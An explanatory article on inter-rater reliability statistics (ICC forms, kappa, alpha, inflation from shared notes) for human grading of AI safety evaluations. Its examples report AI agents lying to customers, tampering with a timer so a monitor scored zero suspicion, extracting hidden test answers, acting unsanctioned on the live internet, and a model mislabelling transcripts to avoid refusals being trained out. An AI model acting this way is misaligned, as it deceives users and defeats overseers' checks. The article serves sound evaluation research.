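# Inter-rater reliability in AI safety evaluations when graders share records

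## What do human graders of AI safety evaluations score, and what do they share?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does something that its developers or the public would not want, such as deceiving a user, helping with a fraud or breaking the rules of its task. Much of this behaviour can't be checked against an answer key, so someone has to read what the model did and judge whether it was unacceptable. Because any one grader can be careless or have unusual standards, evaluators often ask a second person to score the same material. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently the graders score, and evaluators cite high reliability as evidence that the scores can be trusted.

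The usual formulas for inter-rater reliability assume that graders' errors are independent. That assumption fails when the second grader can see the first one's notes, and it is doubtful when both start from the same machine-written summary. How to interpret the reliability figure therefore depends largely on what the graders score and what they share while scoring.

### From a run to a score

KnownLieBench, the benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), puts a language model in the role of a company's customer-service agent. In one scenario, the customer has a right to a refund on the card they paid with, but the company would rather keep the money. The model first answers a neutral question about what the company owes, with no customer present and no pressure, and the later conversation counts only if that answer is right. The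 model then receives a private business objective that favours the company but contains no instruction to lie, and it talks with a simulated customer for up to ten turns. In the paper's example, the agent invents a policy about opened packages and refuses the refund.

The transcript is the log of one such run: prompts, replies, tool calls and any visible reasoning. A grader is a person who scores what the model did against a rubric, the written rules for what counts. In KnownLieBench, scoring a reply as a lie requires a false claim and an exact quotation from the agent as evidence, so the invented policy counts. A reply that steered the customer toward store credit without a false statement would not. Other rubrics require more than a yes-or-no judgment. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that AI agents act on, three psychologists gave each rubric item 0, 1 or 2 points and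 noted where in the transcript they found their evidence.

A grader's record consists of the transcript and any notes, highlights, summaries or earlier scores that come with it. This added material affects grading even when the transcript stays the same. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that its AI reviewers had trouble telling from a transcript whether a model had solved its task, so it added the result to the record. It also added the intended solution, and the reviewers became markedly better at spotting unintended ones. Human graders have the same difficulty when they have never seen the intended solution.

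In some studies, human scores are themselves the finding. After AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data transfers in July 2026, it investigated 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. It concluded that in 10 of those runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Both counts depend on the investigators' judgement of what was unsanctioned.

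Human graders' other job is to check automated judges, which are language models that score outputs. KnownLieBench's eighteen models produced more than 18,000 conversations, far too many for a small team to read closely, so an automated judge labels them and people check the judge separately. In *Agent-ValueBench*, the psychologists scored a sample of 100 transcripts, and the study compared the judge's scores with theirs.

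METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, built a much larger standard of this kind. For its MALT dataset, METR (2025) had contractors and staff review 2,690 agent transcripts for behaviour such as cheating or deliberate underperformance. In one run, the agent was supposed to speed up a piece of code but instead tampered with the clock so that the scoring script would record a thousandth of the elapsed time. An automated monitor gave the run a suspicion score of 0. METR's staff could identify this as an error because they knew about the tampering. If the human reviewer had also overlooked it, METR would have counted the monitor's score as correct.

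The human standard can also exclude cases that people could not decide. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how confidence relates to deception in language models, uses the majority label of its human annotators as the reference for its monitor and drops the items labelled "Unclear".

AI judges need checking. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an AI agent had complied with its operator's instruction in each of 18 transcripts. The agent had refused in all of them, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that non-compliant transcripts would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview returned the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt reversed this consequence, the model mislabeled the same transcripts in 16.7% of calls.

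### How much hangs on the scoring rule

In June, for example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. It does not measure how long the agent can keep running.

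METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, for instance, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated those runs.

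| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left it without data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for assessing a strong model, and the highest figure is well beyond the range its tasks can measure.

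This spread comes from the scoring rule, not from disagreement between graders. METR took one set of runs and treated the cheating attempts in three different ways. The spread would remain even if two graders labelled every run identically.

Graders can also disagree one step earlier, about whether a particular run was cheating at all. METR concedes that whether a model attempted a given behaviour is sometimes open to interpretation. Badly written rules make this worse. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, CAISI had told models not to look up additional information about the vulnerability, but its own staff thought it reasonable to download the software's source code and inspect it. One grader could have failed a run for doing this because the rule's wording prohibited it, while another passed the same run because it fit the rule's intent. CAISI rewrote the rule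 to allow the download.

### Four things that graders can share

Suppose one grader scores the refund conversation, a second rescores the same material, and both wrongly call it honest. A grader's error is the gap between the score they gave and the score the behaviour deserved, so both made the same error. Whether that is a coincidence depends on what the graders shared.

| Shared between the graders | In the refund case | Link between their errors |
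|---|---|---|
| The transcript | Both read the same conversation | Neither influences the other, though a misleading passage can fool both |
| The first grader's notes or score | The second grader reads "policy looks genuine, no lie" | The first grader's mistake can pass to the second |
| Training and rubric | Both learned to accept any policy that the agent cites | Both go wrong on the same kind of conversation |
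| A machine-written summary or score | Both start from a summary that omits the invented policy | Both can inherit the machine's mistake |

Only the first grader's notes and score make one grader's error depend directly on the other's. If the first grader had been more alert and caught the invented policy, the second score might also have changed, but only if the second grader could see the notes. In blind second grading, the second grader gets the transcript without the first grader's notes or score; in visible second grading, the second grader sees one or both. Blind grading can become visible by accident. *Agent-ValueBench* asked its psychologists to write down evidence locations, which is good practice for an audit, but those locations would become a first grader's notes if someone forwarded the sheet to a colleague.

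Shared training and machine-written material can cause two graders to err together, even when the first grader's work has no effect on the second's. A formula that assumes independent errors is therefore still inaccurate, and hiding the first grader's notes does not fix this.

Shared training can give graders the same habit, and the harm depends on which transcripts that habit affects. If it makes both graders one point too strict on every transcript, all the scores drop by a point but the differences between transcripts are unchanged. A habit of leniency only toward agents that cite a policy makes the graders' errors correlated across transcripts.

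A loosely worded rubric could also lead two human graders to make the same mistake, even if they never conferred. Under the loose rubric that Lynch and colleagues first used, judges sometimes reasoned that an ethical refusal was itself a form of compliance. Under a stricter rubric that counted any refusal, delay or questioning as non-compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. Some of that drop occurred because the model stopped returning a usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly by declining.

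Graders using the *Agent-ValueBench* scoring sheet are supposed to assign the lower defensible score when an item is ambiguous. This rule makes independent graders more likely to agree on the items where they would otherwise split, but it doesn't ensure that the lower score is right.

Evaluators use machine-written material because it saves a great deal of reading. CAISI's reviewer models, for example, list the message numbers that a human reviewer should check. But two reviewers who both go straight to message 40 may both leave the rest of the log unread. A machine's verdict can also contradict its own description. In one run by Lynch and colleagues, a Claude Opus 4.6 auditor accurately reported that an agent had refused, then labelled the agent compliant. A grader given only the description would have had enough information to label it correctly. The *Agent-ValueBench* psychologists saw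 neither the automated judge's scores nor the model's name, so the judge's scores could not influence their ratings.

### Reliability, agreement and validity

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored:

reliability = real variance / (real variance + error variance)

Suppose graders rate many refund conversations for deceptiveness from 0 to 10, and the scores have a variance of 5. If 4 of that comes from real differences between the conversations and 1 from grader error, reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, bases its account on this ratio. It treats disagreement between raters and variation between runs of a model as separate sources of noise, so a study that removes one may still have a lot of the other.

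Agreement is how close two graders' scores are, whatever the cause. Two graders who call all of 100 conversations honest agree every time, but their scores have no variance, so they can't be used to distinguish the conversations. A grader who copies a colleague's scores also agrees every time. A grader who always scores two points higher than a colleague never agrees with them, though both rank the conversations in the same order. The common coefficients, the intraclass correlation for numerical scores and kappa for labels, handle these cases differently.

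Validity is whether the scores measure what the evaluator claims they measure. KnownLieBench includes its opening question to support validity. Without it, graders could agree perfectly on which of the agent's statements were false, but the total would still mix lies with honest ignorance, because a model that misread the refund policy would look the same as one that lied about it. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not valid. A thermometer whose readings vary at random isn't valid either, so reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. *Confidently Deceptive* makes a similar point about its own comparison of automated judges, stating that "agreement between judges is not accuracy", since the responses they scored have no true deception label.

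### Replication, verification and consensus

A grader replicates another's rating by scoring the transcript from scratch. In *Colosseum* (2026), a study of collusion among AI agents, three annotators independently rated the same 36 blinded transcripts on three rubrics, for 324 ratings in all. Any agreement between them therefore came from separate readings of the transcripts.

Verification means checking a score that a person or a program has already given. CAISI's human reviewers do this when they follow a message number to a suspected case of cheating. Verification is good at removing false alarms but poor at finding what the first pass missed, since nobody has a reason to open a run that wasn't flagged. METR's run with the tampered clock had a suspicion score of 0, so a checker would not have opened it. CAISI partly allowed for this by deliberately using reviewer models that flagged too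 much and having people remove the false alarms. Even so, the rate at which checkers uphold a score doesn't show how often fresh graders would have given the same one, because a checker only has to find the score defensible.

Consensus means settling a score by discussion, though authors use the word loosely. *Agent-ValueBench* uses "human consensus score" for the average of three psychologists' separate scores. Averaging leaves the original scores available for comparison, but discussion produces only one score per transcript, so any agreement figure has to come from what the graders wrote down before they talked.

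## How are intraclass correlations and kappa computed?

An intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability from numerical scores, such as deceptiveness ratings from 0 to 10. Kappa is for labels, such as "lie" and "no lie", and measures how far two graders' agreement exceeds what chance would produce.

### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose two graders score six refund conversations for deceptiveness. Grader B works blind.

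| Transcript | Grader A | Grader B | Mean | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | −1 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 |

The standard model treats every score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + transcript effect + grader effect + error

The overall mean is 5.5. The transcript effect is the difference between that mean and the transcript's "true score", which is the average it would get over many repeated gradings. A mistake that every grader would make is therefore part of the true score. The grader effect is a grader's general strictness, seen here in B's average of 6 and A's average of 5. Error is whatever remains. On transcript 6, B scored 3 points above A. B usually scores 1 point higher, so the other 2 points count as error.

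*Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979), the paper behind most current practice, divides this remainder into an interaction, such as B's particular dislike of invented policies, and random error. When each grader scores each transcript only once, nobody can tell the two apart. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) adds them and calls the sum noise.

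Analysis of variance measures how much each source of variation contributes. For each source, it computes a mean square, which is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary.

The six transcript means differ from 5.5 by −2.5, −2, 0.5, 1, 3 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 20.5. Each mean covers two scores, so the sum of squares is 41, and dividing by 5 gives a mean square of 8.2. The two grader means are each 0.5 away from 5.5, and the squares add up to 0.5. Each mean covers six scores, so the sum of squares is 3, and dividing by 1 gives a mean square of 3.0. The squared deviations of all twelve scores from 5.5 total 51. Subtracting 41 and 3 leaves a residual sum of squares of 7, and dividing by 5 gives a mean square of 1.4.

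The transcript mean square of 8.2 still contains some grader error, because errors also push the transcript means apart. With two graders and six transcripts, the model predicts these averages over many repetitions of the study:

transcript mean square = 2 × transcript variance + error variance

grader mean square = 6 × grader variance + error variance

residual mean square = error variance

Solving the three equations gives an error variance of 1.4, a transcript variance of (8.2 − 1.4)/2 = 3.4 and a grader variance of (3.0 − 1.4)/6 = 0.27.

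### The six forms of the ICC

Shrout and Fleiss describe six forms of the intraclass correlation, which they label with two numbers. The first number identifies the study design, and the second is 1 for a single grader's score or k for the mean of k graders' scores.

| Design | Variation that counts as error | Calculation for one score | One score | Mean of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1): each transcript has its own graders | Everything within a transcript | 3.27 / (3.27 + 1.67) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
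| ICC(2): the same graders score everything and represent a larger pool | Grader differences and residual | 3.4 / (3.4 + 0.27 + 1.4) | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| ICC(3): the same graders score everything and are the only ones of interest | Residual only | 3.4 / (3.4 + 1.4) | 0.71 | 0.83 |

ICC(1,1) is used for a one-way design, in which a different pair of graders scores each transcript. A low score could then come from a mild conversation or a lenient pair, and there is no way to tell which from the data. The analysis therefore pools the grader and residual sums of squares, 3 + 7 = 10, and divides by 6 to get a within-transcript mean square of 1.67. The transcript variance is (8.2 − 1.67)/2 = 3.27.

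In the example, A and B scored all six transcripts, so a two-way analysis is appropriate and the one-way ICC(1,1) is the wrong form. Shrout and Fleiss warn that ICC(1,1) gives an underestimate on average for such data. Liljequist and colleagues show that this happens because, when graders differ in strictness, the one-way formula wrongly subtracts a fraction of the grader variance from both the numerator and the denominator. The error is small here because A and B differ by only a point on average.

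Of the two-way forms, ICC(2,1) counts that point as error and so measures absolute agreement, meaning whether the graders give the same scores. ICC(3,1) ignores it and measures consistency, meaning whether they find the same differences between transcripts. *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) uses clearer names for the three single-score forms: ICC(1), ICC(A,1) for agreement and ICC(C,1) for consistency.

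The choice of ICC form matters much more when graders differ more in strictness. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, four judges rate six targets, and the mean square between judges is 32.49, against a residual mean square of 1.02. The same ratings give 0.17 for ICC(1,1), 0.29 for ICC(2,1) and 0.71 for ICC(3,1). An evaluator who reports "an ICC of 0.71" without naming the form could be describing graders who disagree widely about how bad the behaviour was.

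### One grader's score or the average of several

Averaging cancels some of the graders' errors. If the errors are independent, the mean of m scores has an error variance m times smaller than that of a single score, while the transcript variance stays the same. The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability r of one score into the reliability of the mean:

reliability of the mean of m scores = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

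With r = 0.67 and two graders, this gives 1.34/1.67 = 0.80, the value of ICC(2,k) in the table. Three graders would raise it to 0.86 and five to 0.91.

The larger number is appropriate only for a study that uses the average. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth by Bayes, who averaged the ratings of 30 observers and correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average. She then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. Shrout and Fleiss recommend reporting both numbers in such cases. *Agent-ValueBench* compares its automated judge with the average of three psychologists' scores, so an average-score ICC would be appropriate for that comparison, but it would exaggerate the reliability of a single psychologist.

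### Choosing a form

Because the forms can give such different results, a researcher could pick whichever makes a grading protocol look best. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark recommend choosing the form based on how the scores will be used. Under their procedure, the researcher considers whether graders overlap across transcripts, whether the scores have absolute or relative uses, whether the final score comes from one grader or several, and whether any gradings are missing.

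An evaluation that fails any transcript scoring 6 or more uses the absolute scores. Agreement is the right standard because a lenient grader changes the result. In the example, A would fail two transcripts and B would fail four. A study that correlates deceptiveness with, say, conversation length uses only the relative scores. Consistency is enough if A and B both score every transcript, because B's extra point then does not affect the correlation.

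Researchers have argued over whether consistency counts as reliability. Bartko insisted on agreement. Shrout and Fleiss replied that when a single judge does all the ratings for a correlation study, the judge's overall strictness cannot change the correlation, so counting it as error would understate the ratings' reliability for that purpose. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't help an evaluator who reports a failure rate.

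Graders can be treated as "random", meaning they stand in for a wider pool, or "fixed", meaning they are the whole population of interest. This choice is separate from the choice between agreement and consistency, though Shrout and Fleiss's six forms tie agreement to random graders and consistency to fixed ones. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should rarely if ever treat graders as fixed. They reason that most studies could have used other graders, that few can have every possible grader score everything, and that if a study did include everyone, it is unclear what an ICC would generalise to. They note that even the US Supreme Court, which may look like a fixed group, changes its members. An evaluator who wants consistency can still treat graders as random and use the ICC(3,1) calculation, which then estimates McGraw and Wong's ICC(C,1).

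Liljequist and colleagues prefer not to choose a model first. They compute all three single-score forms and compare them. Nearly equal values suggest that graders don't differ in overall strictness, and a consistency value well above the agreement value suggests that they do. A formal test divides the grader mean square by the residual mean square. In the example this gives 3.0/1.4 = 2.1, well below the 6.6 needed for significance at the 5% level. But with only six transcripts, the test could easily miss a real difference.

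Large evaluations rarely have every grader read every transcript. In an incomplete design, the graders overlap but score different subsets, so some transcripts get stricter graders than others. A difference in strictness then distorts even relative comparisons. Ten Hove and colleagues add part of the grader variance back into the error of the consistency ICC:

error variance = q × grader variance + residual variance / k

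Here k is the number of graders per transcript, and q measures how little the graders overlap. For each pair of transcripts, we divide the number of graders they share by the product of the numbers of graders who scored each. Then q is 1/k minus the average of this ratio over all pairs.

Suppose three graders work in rotating pairs, so that A and B score two transcripts, A and C score two, and B and C score two. The average overlap term is 0.3, so q is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The next table shows the formula's results for the mean of two scores, using the variances from the six-transcript example and from Shrout and Fleiss's four judges.

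| Who scores what | q | Six-transcript example | Shrout and Fleiss's judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two graders score everything | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Three graders work in rotating pairs | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| A new pair scores each transcript | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Rotating graders barely lowers reliability when they are similarly strict, but lowers it a lot when they aren't. In the bottom row, consistency and agreement are the same.

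When the number of graders varies between transcripts, k is the harmonic mean of the number of graders per transcript, which gives extra weight to transcripts with few graders. In an example from ten Hove and colleagues, four raters coded about 20% of the parents in a study and a single rater coded each of the others. The ordinary average is 1.6 raters per parent, but the harmonic mean is only 1.18. Double-grading a small subset of transcripts lets an evaluator estimate reliability, but it barely improves the reliability of the scores as a whole.

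### How uncertain is an ICC from six transcripts?

Six transcripts are far too few to estimate an ICC precisely. Shrout and Fleiss's 95% interval for ICC(3,1) starts from the ratio of the transcript mean square to the residual mean square, 8.2/1.4 = 5.86. Under the model, chance variation in such ratios follows the F distribution, and the relevant cut-off for this design is 7.15. Dividing the ratio by the cut-off gives a lower limit of 0.82, and multiplying them gives an upper limit of 41.9. For two graders, each limit F converts to an ICC as (F − 1)/(F + 1), so the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.95.

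The interval for ICC(2,1) is harder to calculate because ICC(2,1) depends on three mean squares. *Approximate Interval Estimation for a Certain Intraclass Correlation Coefficient*, by Fleiss and Shrout, gives an approximation, which here runs from about −0.03 to 0.94. The six transcripts are therefore compatible with anything from scores that carry no information about the transcripts to nearly perfect reliability. With sixty transcripts and the same ratio of 5.86, the interval for ICC(3,1) would have run from about 0.56 to 0.81.

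This uncertainty affects how many graders a study should hire. Shrout and Fleiss recommend running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards from the lower end of the interval:

graders needed = target × (1 − lower limit) / (lower limit × (1 − target))

For a target of 0.80, the formula gives two graders using the point estimate of 0.67, and four using the lower limit of 0.56 from the hypothetical sixty transcripts. With the real six, the lower limit is below zero, and the formula gives no usable answer. More graders in the pilot would also help. According to ten Hove and colleagues, two per transcript are enough to compute an ICC, but an accurate estimate takes at least three.

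### Kappa for yes/no labels

Many rubrics ask only whether a behaviour occurred. Suppose A and B each read 100 transcripts and label whether the agent lied.

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| A: no | 6 | 82 | 88 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 8 + 82 = 90 of 100 transcripts, or 0.90. Much of this agreement would occur even if their labels were unrelated, because both say no most of the time. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, gives a similar example in which two observers who each say yes to 80% of cases at random still agree on 68%.

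Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to discount this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Grader A says yes to 12% of transcripts and grader B to 14%. If their labels were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.12 × 0.14 = 0.017 of the transcripts and both would say no to 0.88 × 0.86 = 0.757. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.774. Observed agreement is 0.900, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.774)/(1 − 0.774) = 0.56. This means the graders achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

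*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) describes values above about 0.75 as excellent agreement beyond chance, values below about 0.40 as poor, and the range between as fair to good. It also notes that Landis and Koch, who proposed the best-known set of such bands, admitted that theirs were "clearly arbitrary". The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.80 for the example, which overlaps all three of the *Beyond kappa* bands. The interval is this wide even with 100 transcripts because so few of them contain a lie.

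For ordered labels, such as the 0, 1 or 2 points in *Agent-ValueBench*, a weighted kappa gives partial credit when graders choose different but nearby labels. If the weights fall with the square of the distance between labels, this kappa can be interpreted as a two-way ICC with random graders, a result by Fleiss and Cohen that Banerjee and colleagues cite. Another version, the intraclass kappa, is the one-way ICC of labels coded as 0 and 1. It is also 0.56 in the 100-transcript example, so coefficients for numbers and coefficients for labels are more closely related than they seem.

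### Rare behaviour and Krippendorff's alpha

Safety evaluators often look for very rare behaviour, which can make kappa low even when graders usually agree. Two graders might agree on 90 of 100 transcripts, with each saying yes to five of the ten they disagree on. Their kappa is 0.80 if they both say yes to 45 transcripts and both say no to 45, but 0.11 if they both say yes to one and both say no to 89.

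A few rare cases can therefore change kappa substantially. In the main example, if B had missed three of the eight lies that both graders caught, agreement would have fallen only from 0.90 to 0.87, but kappa would have fallen from 0.56 to 0.36. The drop in kappa is more informative for an evaluator who cares about catching lies.

Because of this sensitivity, Banerjee and colleagues warn, the same raters can get different kappas in two populations if the condition is more common in one of them. A safety team that double-grades mostly flagged transcripts should expect a different kappa on unflagged ones, even if its graders are just as careful. ICCs depend on the sample too. If the transcript variance in the numerical example were half as large and the graders erred as much as before, ICC(2,1) would drop from 0.67 to 0.50.

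Krippendorff's alpha is a coefficient for both kinds of data. *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data* groups it with kappa, as a coefficient based on agreements and disagreements, and adds that it also applies to continuous scores. Its formula counts disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For yes/no labels, observed disagreement is the share of transcripts on which the graders differ, 0.10 in the example. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ, which is 0.227. Alpha is therefore 0.56. For numerical scores, squared differences replace mismatches. The squared differences between A's and B's six pairs of scores average 3.33, and those between two scores drawn at random from all twelve average 9.27, so alpha is 0.64, close to the one-way ICC of 0.66. Alpha can also be computed with several graders and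 missing gradings, which makes it convenient for incomplete data. Like the other coefficients, it does not show whether graders reached their scores separately.

### Where independence enters

Covariance measures how much two sets of scores rise and fall together. In the numerical example, A's scores differ from A's average by −3, −1, 0, 2, 3 and −1, and B's differ from B's average by −2, −3, 1, 0, 3 and 1. Multiplying the pairs gives 6, 3, 0, 0, 9 and −1, which add up to 17. Dividing by 5 gives a covariance of 3.4.

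That is exactly the transcript variance computed earlier from the mean squares. With two graders, the two calculations always give the same number. But if the errors are unrelated to the transcripts' true scores, the model implies something more general:

covariance of two graders' scores = transcript variance + covariance of their errors

If the graders' errors are independent, the last term is zero, so the analyst can treat all 3.4 as transcript variance. The analyst cannot confirm independence from the twelve scores, because they would look the same if 2.4 came from the transcripts and 1.0 from errors the graders shared.

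Shrout and Fleiss assume independence in two senses. They describe a typical study in which judges rate each target "independently", which is a rule about procedure. In their one-way model, they also assume that the error terms are statistically independent, and from this they conclude that the target variance equals the covariance between two ratings of the same target. Graders who follow the procedure can still make correlated errors because of shared training.

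In Shrout and Fleiss's model for fixed judges, the covariance between two judges' ratings is smaller than the target variance rather than equal to it. The model requires the interaction terms for each target to add up to zero, so if one judge reacts unusually harshly to a target, the others must offset it. This makes the terms negatively correlated, which lowers the covariance. Shrout and Fleiss adjust their formulas for this dependence, which follows from their definition of a fixed judge, but not for judges who influence one another.

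McGraw and Wong's forms also depend on the errors being independent. Liljequist and colleagues rework the theory that McGraw and Wong share with Shrout and Fleiss. They draw the noise in each score separately from a normal distribution and state that the noise terms are independent. AgreeStat's handbook chapter *Intraclass Correlations in One-Factor Studies* also assumes that all error effects are pairwise independent.

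Independence plays two roles in kappa. First, chance agreement is calculated by multiplying A's rate of yes by B's, as if their labels were unrelated. This gives a baseline that evaluators hope real graders will exceed. Second, according to Banerjee and colleagues, Cohen required that the raters "operate independently". This requirement allows an evaluator to attribute the excess over chance to the transcripts. With two labels, the excess again depends on covariance. A and B both say yes to 0.08 of the transcripts, against 0.017 by chance, and the difference of 0.063 is the covariance of their labels when yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The numerator of kappa is exactly twice this covariance, or 0.126.

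Even graders who work separately may make errors that are not statistically independent. Banerjee and colleagues report an argument by Irwig and Groeneveld about yes/no labels that rest on an underlying scale, such as how misleading a reply is. Cases close to the cut-off are hard for everyone, so one rater's chance of mislabelling a case is linked to another's. Irwig and Groeneveld worked on chest X-rays, but the same problem arises when graders label a half-true statement about a refund policy.

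Research teams often hold calibration sessions, in which raters discuss their scores and decide what to do about large differences. An ICC computed from the scores after such a session no longer estimates the correlation between two independent raters, so ten Hove and colleagues say that researchers cannot treat it as a measure of reliability. They still find the sessions useful for showing a team where its raters differ and how it might make the next round of ratings more reliable.

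## What does seeing the first grader's notes do to the coefficient?

Suppose grader B scores the six refund conversations again, this time with A's scores in view, and moves each score halfway to A's.

| Transcript | Grader A | B, blind | B, after seeing A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

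The same analysis of variance as before now gives very different results.

| | B blind | B sees A's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript variance | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Grader variance | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Error variance | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The ICC rises even though nobody has learned anything new about the transcripts. B has halved every difference from A, which cuts the error variance to a quarter because variance depends on squared differences. The estimated transcript variance, which equals the covariance of the two sets of scores, rises because each of B's scores is now the average of B's original score and A's, including A's mistakes. On transcript 6, A gave 4 and B originally gave 7. If B was right, A's mistake has pulled B's score down to 5.5, which accounts for part of the rise in the ICC.

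This is an old problem in psychometrics. Guttman (1953), in *Reliability formulas that do not assume experimental independence*, found that when the parts of a total score may influence one another, data from a single test yield only lower bounds on the score's reliability. For repeated ratings of student work, Wilson and Hoskens (2001), in *The Rater Bundle Model*, observed that models that ignore the dependence between ratings underestimate measurement error and overestimate reliability.

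### The inflation formula

The size of the overestimate depends on two quantities. Blind reliability (λ) is the reliability of one grader's score, estimated from graders who do not influence each other. The error correlation (ρ) is the correlation between two graders' errors on the same transcript.

Suppose the graders are equally strict and have equal error variances, and rescale the scores so that their total variance is 1. The transcripts then account for λ of the variance and error for the remaining 1 − λ. The covariance of the graders' errors is ρ × (1 − λ). As the previous section showed, the covariance of their scores is the transcript variance plus the covariance of their errors. Dividing by the total variance of 1 gives the ICC:

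observed ICC = λ + (1 − λ) × ρ

The second term is the inflation. With λ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, it adds 0.2 and the observed ICC is 0.8.

| Blind reliability λ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Seeing the first grader's notes raises the coefficient most for poor graders, because they have the most error to share. The gap in reliability between the top and bottom rows is 0.6 under blind grading but only 0.12 when ρ is 0.8. A team that compared two rubrics while letting second graders see the first grader's notes could therefore miss a large difference between them. An observed ICC of 0.8 could even come from graders who can't tell the transcripts apart (λ = 0) but whose errors correlate at 0.8.

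Researchers dispute whether correlated errors can push a coefficient above the true reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021, *Part II*) challenge the criticism that Cronbach's alpha, a reliability coefficient for tests made of several items, wrongly ignores correlated errors. The answer depends largely on what counts as error. A leniency that every trained grader shares is part of the "true score", so λ already includes it. But A's slip on transcript 6 remains error even after B copies it, because another first grader would probably not have made it.

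### Copied labels

For yes/no labels, suppose the second grader copies a fraction c of the first grader's labels, chosen at random, and labels the rest blind. The graders agree on all the copied labels and agree at their usual rate on the others:

observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × blind agreement

If both graders use each label equally often, meaning that A says yes as often as B does, copying leaves chance agreement unchanged. Putting the new agreement into the formula for kappa then gives:

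observed kappa = c + (1 − c) × blind kappa

This is the ICC formula with c in place of ρ. In the earlier example of 100 transcripts, blind kappa was 0.56. If B copies half of A's labels, the formula gives 0.78, which moves the result from "fair to good" to "excellent" on the bands in *Beyond kappa*. The exact value is 0.77 because A and B said yes at slightly different rates.

Copying also hides possible lies. Working blind, B flagged six transcripts that A had passed. After B copies half the labels, about three of those flags are gone. Disagreements fall from ten to five, so a team that sends them to a third person would send half as many. Some of the missing cases may be lies that B would have caught.

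### Anchoring on the first score

Graders who see a colleague's score probably don't copy it outright very often. They may instead form their own view and then shift it toward the number in front of them, an effect known as anchoring. A simple model treats the second score as a weighted average:

second score = (1 − w) × own judgement + w × first score

The weight w is 0 for a blind grader and 1 for a pure copyist. In the six-transcript example it was 0.5.

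If λ = 0.6, w = 0.5 and a blind score has total variance 1, each grader's own judgement has an error variance of 0.4. The covariance of the two final scores is the transcript variance plus half of the first grader's error variance, or 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The error in the second score is the average of two independent errors, so its variance is 0.2 and the score's total variance is 0.8. The correlation between the scores is 0.8/√(1 × 0.8) = 0.89.

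An evaluator who puts 0.89 into the Spearman-Brown formula gets a reliability of 0.94 for the mean of the two scores, but the actual reliability is 0.71. Half of the second score comes from the first grader's judgement, so the mean gives that judgement a weight of 0.75 and the second grader's a weight of 0.25. The error variance of the mean is (0.75² + 0.25²) × 0.4 = 0.25, and its reliability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.25) = 0.71. With two blind graders, the mean would have a reliability of 0.75.

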